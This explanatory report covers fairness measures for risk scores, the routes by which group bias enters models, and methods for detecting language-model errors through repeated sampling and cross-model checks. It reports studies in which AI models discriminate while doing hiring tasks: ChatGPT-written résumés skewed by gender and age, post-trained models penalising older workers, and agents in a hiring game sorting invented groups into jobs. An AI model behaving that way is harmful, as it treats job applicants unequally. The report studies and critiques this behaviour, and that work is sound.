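The difference matters most if police catch one group more often. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. They thought this was less of a problem for violent crime, but *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the chance of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the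 offender's race.

COMPAS's unequal error rates would not necessarily disappear if the true base rates were equal. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by supposing that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but that police missed more of the white reoffenders. This would mean that about 294 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had in fact reoffended. If COMPAS had rated these hidden reoffenders like the rest of the 1,488, 69 of them would have had the higher-risk label and 225 would not. The false-negative rate for white defendants would then rise from 48% to 54%, further from the 28% for Black defendants, and their false-positive rate would stay at 23%. Nobody knows how COMPAS rated the hidden reoffenders, so Fogliato and colleagues considered every possible split, and most splits widened the gaps. With equal base rates, the theorem would no longer require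 any gap, and Northpointe's defence would be much weaker.

Flawed outcome data also affect the common argument that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that accuracy is usually measured against rearrest, so a fairer model may appear less accurate only because it no longer reproduces police behaviour. They also estimate that Black defendants get risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. The reliability of that estimate depends on which characteristics are used to decide who is similar.

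A data-processing error also inflated the overall rearrest rate in ProPublica's figures from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the error changes precision but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Developers can't avoid the conflict just by editing the data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who edited hiring data in this way. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

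A model can also change base rates itself, if people change their behaviour in response to how it treats them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal precision can then coexist, even between groups that differ substantially. This may be relevant where people can respond to a rule, but it helps little with a disease that patients can't choose to avoid.

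### Choosing a measure by the harm

If a model can't satisfy every measure, it makes sense to choose one based on which mistake does the most damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because the main danger is missing someone. For detention it suggests equal false-positive rates, because a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to all patients needs a calibrated score.

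Chouldechova considers a hypothetical court that jails everyone with a higher-risk label for 12 months and releases everyone else. ProPublica's error rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants (12 × (0.449 − 0.235) ≈ 2.6).

The same score can serve several purposes, however. ProPublica notes that judges use such scores to decide on release and sentences, and also to choose people for drug treatment. If a high score gets someone useful help, the harmful mistake is to miss a person who needs it, so a fairness measure that suits detention may not suit treatment. People may also disagree about which harm is worse, and they can't settle that with mathematics.

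### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't justify every disparity. If postcode has nothing to do with how well people work, the employer with the postcode penalty can't blame the disparity on unequal base rates. Removing the penalty would make the scores fairer and more accurate.

A more accurate model can narrow even an unavoidable gap in false-positive rates. If the model for groups A and B had a precision of 0.9 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, its false-positive rates would be 10% and 4%, instead of 40% and 17%. Far fewer people would suffer from the errors, although group A's rate would still be 2.3 times as high as group B's. That ratio depends only on the base rates when both groups have the same precision and false-negative rate.

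All of these measures count decisions, and most also compare those decisions with outcomes. They work for a language model that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject", but not for one that drafts emails, which has no false-positive rate. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can't make a general-purpose model fair by even one measure, because there are too many combinations of populations, uses and sensitive traits, each with its own requirements. Removing those traits from the training text isn't practical either. For example, in a story about a woman who grew up in Portugal and finds it easy to travel in South America, deleting her origin removes the hint that she speaks Portuguese and is visiting Brazil.

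Researchers can still compare the tone or content of text about different groups, but the right result is often unclear. Anthis and colleagues mention the open question of whether a search for "CEO" should show equal numbers of women and men or reflect the proportions among real chief executives. Despite their paper's title, they argue from practical obstacles rather than proving a theorem like Kleinberg and colleagues'. They recommend testing models in specific contexts, where it is easier to say who might be harmed and how.

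## How group bias enters a trained model

Group bias can enter a model at any stage, from the developers' choice of what it should predict through to its daily use. Unequal base rates make some gaps between groups unavoidable, but many biases come from choices the developers could have made differently.

### Choosing what to predict

Developers often can't measure what they want to predict, so they train the model on a proxy. American hospitals did this with a program meant to find patients who needed extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the program's inputs, scores and training target, which companies rarely let outsiders see.

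The hospital in the study used the scores to fill a care programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile for enrolment. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

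The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

However, the score was well calibrated as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending tended to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient.

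To test whether the choice of target caused the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic illnesses that flared up that year. The illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

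This experiment shows that the choice of target caused the difference in results, because the models differed in nothing else. The evidence on why Black patients cost less is mostly observational. The paper lists poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes as possible reasons. It also cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

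The paper gives a larger headline figure, estimating that without the bias, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to a model in advance, so the retrained models better indicate what changing the prediction target could achieve.

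Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If they had picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level, it would have been 26.9%.

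### Training on fewer examples from one group

Even a model trained to predict the right thing can serve a small group badly because most of its training examples come from a larger one. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 electricians, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority. In both groups, experience ranges evenly from zero to ten years. Majority electricians can work alone after six years. Minority electricians had a more intensive apprenticeship abroad and can work alone after four. The model must use one cut-off in years of experience for everyone, and training favours the one that produces the fewest mistakes.

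| Years of experience required | Mistakes, majority | Mistakes, minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

For each year the cutoff is set below six, the model accepts 90 majority electricians who aren't ready, while for each year it is set above four, the model rejects only 10 minority electricians who are. Training therefore sets the cutoff at six years. The model is right about 98% of people, but it rejects 20 of the 60 minority electricians who are ready and makes no mistakes about the majority. It also accepts 40% of each group, so a check for equal selection rates would not detect the bias.

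Collecting more data on the minority would solve only part of the problem. With 500 electricians from each group, any cut-off between four and six years produces 100 mistakes, so training no longer favours the majority. But a single cut-off still can't fit both groups. The model would need another input, such as where each person trained, to get everyone right.

Small samples cause a second problem, which remains even if the model has a separate rule for each group. An average estimated from 100 people has about three times the margin of error of one estimated from 900, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The direction of the error is random, since a different 100 people might have pushed the estimate the other way. But once the model's weights are fixed, the same error applies systematically to every minority applicant.

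The arithmetic shows that uneven data can cause group bias, but not that it has done so in any real product. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research in which facial recognition systems performed worse on women and Black people. Uneven training data would produce that pattern, but so could other things, such as poor lighting or camera settings. To show that the training data caused the gap, researchers would have to retrain a system on a different mix of faces and see whether the gap changed.

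### Deleting race or sex from the inputs

The hospital program used patients' age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not their race. These inputs were enough to reproduce the difference in spending between Black and white patients.

Suppose a company's managers hired 50% of majority applicants but only 30% of minority applicants with the same qualifications. Developers delete race from the records of these decisions but keep postcode, then train a model on them. The applicants come from two postcodes, with 1,000 in each. Minority applicants make up 80% of the total in the northern postcode and 10% in the southern one.

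The managers' overall hiring rate was 34% in the north (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50%) and 48% in the south (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 50%). Since the applicants are otherwise alike, the model learns these two rates and uses them as scores. Because most minority applicants live in the north, their average score is 36%, compared with 45% for majority applicants.

Deleting race has cut the gap from 20 percentage points to about 10. In this set-up, the part that remains follows a simple rule:

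remaining gap = R² × original gap

R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the other inputs can predict. For postcode alone it is about 0.5. If the developers add first names, schools and hobbies, R² may approach 1, and nearly all of the original gap comes back. This can happen without a separate step to infer race, because the model only has to match past decisions. Hiring models trained on a company's current employees can reproduce old preferences in the same way. Majority applicants in the north are also worse off, since their score drops from 50% to 34%.

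Deleting the proxies as well would often remove useful information. A patient's medications, for example, may be related to race, but they are some of the best evidence of illness. Deletion can even make a model less fair. The place where the electricians trained is a near-perfect proxy for their group, but the model needs that information to stop rejecting capable minority applicants.

The hospital case shows that a model can still be biased after race is removed from its inputs. Measuring how much any single proxy contributed would require comparing models with and without each input, which the case doesn't do.

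### Stereotypes in text and images

Developers usually train language models on huge amounts of web text instead of picking a list of inputs. Stereotypes may be common in that text even if they don't match reality. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied a stereotype they could check against official figures. The US census has shown no clear difference between the ages of working women and men since 2009, but women look younger than men online.

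Researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia, IMDb (a film database), Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men in every dataset. Because people might misjudge women's ages from photographs, the researchers also used celebrity pictures with known ages. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. The selection of people shown is therefore skewed, even though each picture may be accurate.

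The researchers found a similar pattern in text. They measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", with gender and age. Categories it associated more with men also tended to be the ones it associated with older people, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models gave similar results.

The web text these models learned from is the obvious source of the association, but this part of the study shows only a correlation, because nobody changed the text and retrained the models to see if the association disappeared. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) examined the influence of training data more directly and concluded that language models can absorb the biases in their training text.

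Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether the stereotype affects what a chatbot does. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Each prompt gave an occupation and one of 16 female or 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them.

When ChatGPT wrote résumés for female names, the invented applicants were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. Compared with résumés that ChatGPT wrote without any name, the women were younger and the men were older. The names caused these differences, because nothing else in the request changed. The prompts never stated the applicant's gender, so the name acted as a proxy for it.

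ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

The scoring results are weaker evidence than the writing results that age itself caused the difference. ChatGPT was scoring résumés it had written itself, and older applicants would normally have longer careers. A higher score for a 55-year-old might therefore reflect experience more than age. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to change only the age on each résumé.

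The study also included an experiment that suggests how the stereotype might persist. Of the 459 participants, some searched Google for images of occupations, while others searched for unrelated things such as apples. Those who picked a picture of a woman for an occupation gave an average age for its workers that was 5.5 years lower than the average given by those who picked a picture of a man. The participants chose their own pictures, so part of that gap may come from what they already believed. If such beliefs shape what people write and post, later models will learn from that material.

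### Changes during post-training

Post-training can reduce a bias that a model picked up from the web, hide it or add a new one. Suppose raters mark down every answer that openly states a stereotype. The model will learn to avoid such statements, but it may still score applicants unequally if nobody rated those scores. The raters may also have their own biases. A reward model learns to predict their preferences and then grades many more answers, so it can spread those biases through the rest of the training.

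Researchers can look for such effects by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) did this with multiple-choice hiring questions, as part of a study of models from ten providers. The post-trained models were better at choosing applicants on qualifications and similar traits. But they were also 3.6% less likely than their base versions to hire older workers, and this new bias was much the same across models.

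The uniformity matters because discrimination used to vary a lot between employers, so an applicant rejected by one company might do better at the next. If most companies use models with the same bias, the same people can be rejected everywhere. *Monocultural Biases* calls this systemic exclusion, and found that its rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the demographic group. The new age-related bias made these rates more unequal.

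The two versions of a model share the same pretraining, so the comparison points to something in post-training. It can't identify the cause, which might be the raters, the reward model or the sample answers. Base models, which have had less training in following instructions, may also handle multiple-choice questions differently. Stronger evidence would come from training one base model several times with different raters and comparing the results.

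This age bias seems to contradict the ChatGPT study, in which older applicants scored higher. The most likely explanation is that older applicants also had more experience in the résumés ChatGPT wrote, so the benefit of experience could hide a penalty for age. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and neither result establishes a general rule about how AI treats older people.

### Biases that models learn while working

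A model can also develop a bias after training, from its own decisions. The record of earlier decisions stays in the conversation and influences later ones, even though the model's weights don't change. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented groups, so the models couldn't have learned stereotypes about them from the web.

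The model plays a consultant who fills jobs in a fictional city. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model picks an applicant and learns whether the hire succeeded. Its goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. It isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

The jobs fall into four types, with doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor as examples. The researchers measured how unevenly each group's hires fell across the four types, using entropy, a measure of spread. Four equally likely types have an entropy of 2 bits, and the sorting score is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups' jobs:

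sorting score = 2 − average entropy

The score is 0 if every group is spread evenly across all four job types, 1 if each group is split evenly between only two, and 2 if each group has just one.

Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times with each of 16 models under each style of prompt, and compared the results with those of people who played it in an earlier experiment. (Yildirim (2026) reports 15 models in the news article *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, but the paper lists 16.) The frontier models here are the most advanced ones the researchers tested from each family.

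| Who chose the applicants | Sorting score |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

With only 40 hires, random assignment doesn't come out perfectly even, so it doesn't score 0. People sorted the groups far more than chance would, and the frontier models on average sorted them more than people did.

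Which group got which jobs mostly varied from run to run. The Tufa might be doctors in one game and janitors in the next. The tendency to sort is systematic, but its direction is largely random, so a test that averages over many runs could find little bias against any particular group. A city that relied on one such consultant would have only one run, and a group could find itself shut out of medicine for the whole of it. (Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered directly, its assignments were more alike across runs, which could mean that it reacted to the names or to the order of the applicants.)

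Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that the model explores too little. Suppose the first doctor hired is a Tufa and does well, as 90% of hires do. The model then picks another Tufa for the next doctor's job, who probably does well too, and it never learns that an Aima would have done just as well. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had already offered this explanation for inaccurate stereotypes in people.

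When all groups are equally good, repeating a successful choice doesn't lower the employer's success rate. The researchers therefore ran a version in which each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. In this version, the lack of exploration leaves the employer with false beliefs about the groups as well as an unfair workforce.

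Other changes to the game support the explanation. When applicants succeeded only 10% of the time, frequent failures gave the models a reason to try other groups, and sorting fell. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick's sorting fell to 0.31, close to random assignment. Adding diversity to the stated goal was the most reliable fix, and brought sorting below the random level in almost every model except Gemini. But raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes the models' choice of words more random, produced no significant drop in three of the four models tested. More random wording evidently doesn't substitute for deliberately trying to learn about other applicants.

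This is good evidence of what causes sorting in the game, since the groups were equal by design and the researchers changed one condition at a time. It is weaker evidence of how much sorting would occur in a real company, where a recruiter sees much more than an applicant's group. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education cut the sorting score by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape, which are less relevant, cut it by 0.42. With the relevant details, most models came close to random assignment, but Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7.

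Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors in every family Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. These newer models tend to do better on BBQ, a benchmark that uses single questions to test for known stereotypes, so a developer relying on BBQ would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The trend across models is only a correlation, because newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and post-training. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results and so are quicker to repeat what worked. This explanation fits the game with equal groups, but it fits less well with the version in which two frontier models could hardly tell the best group from the worst. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued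 in newer models.

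## Experiments that repeat the same question

Asking a model the same question many times can expose random errors without an answer key, but not a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Researchers therefore also compare one model's answers with another's, which helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Counting differently worded answers can overstate disagreement, because a model may word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris."

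To calculate it, Farquhar and colleagues first ask the model the question ten times at a temperature of 1. Another language model then sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true unless the other is true as well. The sorting takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match if the question was about France's capital. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

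semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the answers that fall in one group. (The standard version also uses the probabilities that the model gave to its answers, but simple counting works about as well.)

Suppose a model answers the question about the cancer drug Sotorasib ten times.

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten name KRAS G12C, in different words | 0 |
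| Six name KRAS G12C, three KRAS G12D and one another protein | 0.90 |
| All ten name different proteins | 2.30 |

The score measures only how spread out the answers are. If six answers had been G12D and three G12C, it would still be 0.90, even though the most common answer would now be wrong.

The sorting can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not the other way round, so the answers fell into two groups. The model therefore looked uncertain even though its answers were compatible.

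Researchers usually evaluate such measures by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 0.9 and 0.2, and two right answers have entropies of 0.5 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

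In 2024, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of five question sets and six models. Naive entropy, which also counts differences in wording, averaged 0.691, and a method that had the model estimate whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698. The six models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and are now far behind the best current models, but researchers still compare newer detectors with semantic entropy.

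These scores covered every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy isn't designed to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the average score of 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. The average also doesn't show how badly it does on errors that a model repeats.

Longer texts must first be split into claims, because a model that writes the same biography twice may mention the person's family in one version and their career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of those answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

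### Errors that survive repetition

*Too Consistent to Detect* tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, which the method is expected to miss. The study recorded each model's answer at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word, and then drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

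This is a strict definition, because a model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time has only a 46% chance of repeating it in all 15 samples (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). Some of the errors counted as inconsistent in the study may therefore be almost entirely systematic. More samples or a higher temperature would make more errors count as inconsistent, so the counts depend on these settings.

To compare detection methods fairly, the researchers built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. One contained only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones, with the same number of right answers added to each. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta, on SciQ, a set of science questions:

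| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors. That makes sense, because an error that never changes has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary a little. A filter based on semantic entropy would therefore pass such errors at least as readily as right answers. Results were similar for the other three models in the comparison, with semantic entropy scoring between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors.

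These errors didn't become rarer with size in the nine Qwen and Llama models tested, which had between 1 and 72 billion parameters and were all released in 2024. The paper suggests that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause the errors, but it doesn't test either explanation.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between transient and stubborn hallucinations, and notes that stubborn ones look statistically like solid knowledge. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors by whether they persist when the prompt changes, which is a harder test than changing the random seed. In its example, two versions of Llama 3-8B make the same mistake on a medical question, but only the version trained to follow instructions gives that wrong answer consistently. An ordinary benchmark would score the two the same.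 The paper argues that they do different harm, because the inconsistent model's confident answer hides its uncertainty, while the consistent model spreads misinformation.

### Looking inside a second model

The last two rows of the table use probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text, and predicts whether an answer is wrong. Researchers train it on answers they have already marked as right or wrong.

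*Too Consistent to Detect* adds a second model, called the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe reads the verifier's activations. A weighted average combines the two probes:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

The researchers choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that works best on a separate set of marked answers. The verifier generates no text, so this takes much less compute than generating ten or more extra answers.

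Adding the verifier improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models on both question sets, by 0.015 to 0.082 when the training and test questions came from the same set. It also helped when they came from different sets, the situation a user asking about a new subject would face, but the scores were mostly lower.

The gain could come from using a different model or simply from using a better one. A comparison of verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825, suggests that both matter. The probe on Llama 3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination, so the first model's activations added very little. The best weight for Qwen2.5-72B was 1, which ignores the first model's probe. But Llama 3.2-3B, which is smaller than the model it was checking, raised the combined score to 0.845 even though its own probe scored only 0.813, so it must have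 carried some information that the first model's probe missed.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

*Too Consistent to Detect* counts errors that stay the same each time a question is repeated. Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, and their results seem at first to conflict with that paper's.

They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three answers with each set. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and repairs to real software.

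On questions where the models reasoned for longer, a larger share of the error came from variance. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so this alone doesn't show that length matters. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. The share of error from variance was clearly higher in the longer half, though accuracy was about the same in both halves.

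Even this doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may keep reasoning when an attempt is already going wrong. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets instead, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of inconsistency than a cause of it.

The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones variance made up a growing share of the error, although that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate at every level, while variance fell much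 more slowly on hard questions.

These results are compatible with a stable number of self-consistent errors. Suppose a small model makes 100 self-consistent and 300 inconsistent errors on a set of easy factual questions, and a larger model makes 100 self-consistent and 50 inconsistent errors. The share of errors that vary falls from 75% to 33%, a decline like the one Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions. SciQ and TriviaQA, the two question sets in *Too Consistent to Detect*, mostly ask for short facts, which require little reasoning, so two runs have few chances to diverge. A hard science problem takes many steps, and each run can go wrong at a different one. This would explain the difference, but testing it would require applying both measures to the same models and questions, which neither paper does.

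Error-incoherence can also make a good model look less consistent than a bad one. Suppose one model answers correctly in nine runs out of ten, while another gives the same wrong answer in nine runs and the right answer in one. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance is 0.09 for both models. But bias² is only 0.01 for the good model and 0.81 for the bad one, so the good model's error-incoherence is 90% and the bad model's is 10%. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from Hägele and colleagues and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size. The claim that larger models fail less predictably on hard questions therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

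To count contradictions, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either have an obviously good answer or involve high stakes, then asked each model every question 20 times. A language model grouped the answers into positions, treating two answers as different only if no one could sincerely hold both. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the recent Claude Fable, averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had trained on narrow bad habits contradicted themselves far more. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was.

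The test can't show whether a consistent answer is true, and it isn't presented as proof that the leading models are coherent. But its results suggest that unclear questions cause some of the variation in other studies.

### Does reasoning make errors more alike?

Qwen3 can answer with its reasoning switched on or off, so the effect of reasoning can be tested without changing the model's weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the model both ways on five benchmarks, with eight answers to each problem. The main measure is the chance that two of a model's wrong answers to the same problem match. If four wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", 7 of the 15 possible pairs match, giving 0.47.

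In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning switched on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the match rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The model also made fewer errors when it reasoned, so the two rates came from different sets of problems. But when only problems with at least two errors in both conditions were counted, reasoning still raised the match rate in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

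This result may be compatible with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more variable failures, though the two seem to conflict. Althoubi compares wrong answers only with each other, so a model that gives the right answer in four runs and the same wrong answer in the other four has perfectly matching errors, even though its answers vary a lot. Althoubi also compares reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compare longer reasoning with shorter. Reasoning may narrow the wrong answers to a few plausible ones, even if an unusually long run makes the model's final answer harder to predict.

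Agreement between runs can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected in sets of 50 per question. On GPQA's multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases.

Some of the agreement between repeated answers came from the position of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common choice had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's on only 35%. Both models also tended not to choose option D, whatever its content. Asking a question 50 times with the options in the same order won't reveal this effect.

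### When different models make the same mistake

A second model can expose a repeated error only if it doesn't make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
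|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Errors were correlated in résumé screening too, which matters if many employers use such models.

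The random baseline makes the agreement look somewhat more surprising than it is. Exam writers include wrong options meant to tempt people, and some tempt more than others. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last, two unrelated models will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A figure of 60% therefore doesn't require the models to share an unusual flaw. But whatever the cause, a model that grades another without an answer key will mark wrong answers as right whenever it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader.

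How often two models fail together depends on how often each one fails, as well as on how closely their errors match. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

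Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap we would expect if the errors were unrelated, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlation.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%.

| Correlation | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
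|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the weaker model would expose nine in ten of the better model's mistakes, but if their errors were as correlated as possible, it would expose none, even though neither model would be less accurate.

The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured in 15 models from five families, with probes that read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, so using models from different families had no benefit.

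Choosing a checker from a different model family helps so little partly because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest depends on how accurate the models are. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a developer who wants a reliable checker would do better to test particular pairs than to choose by brand.

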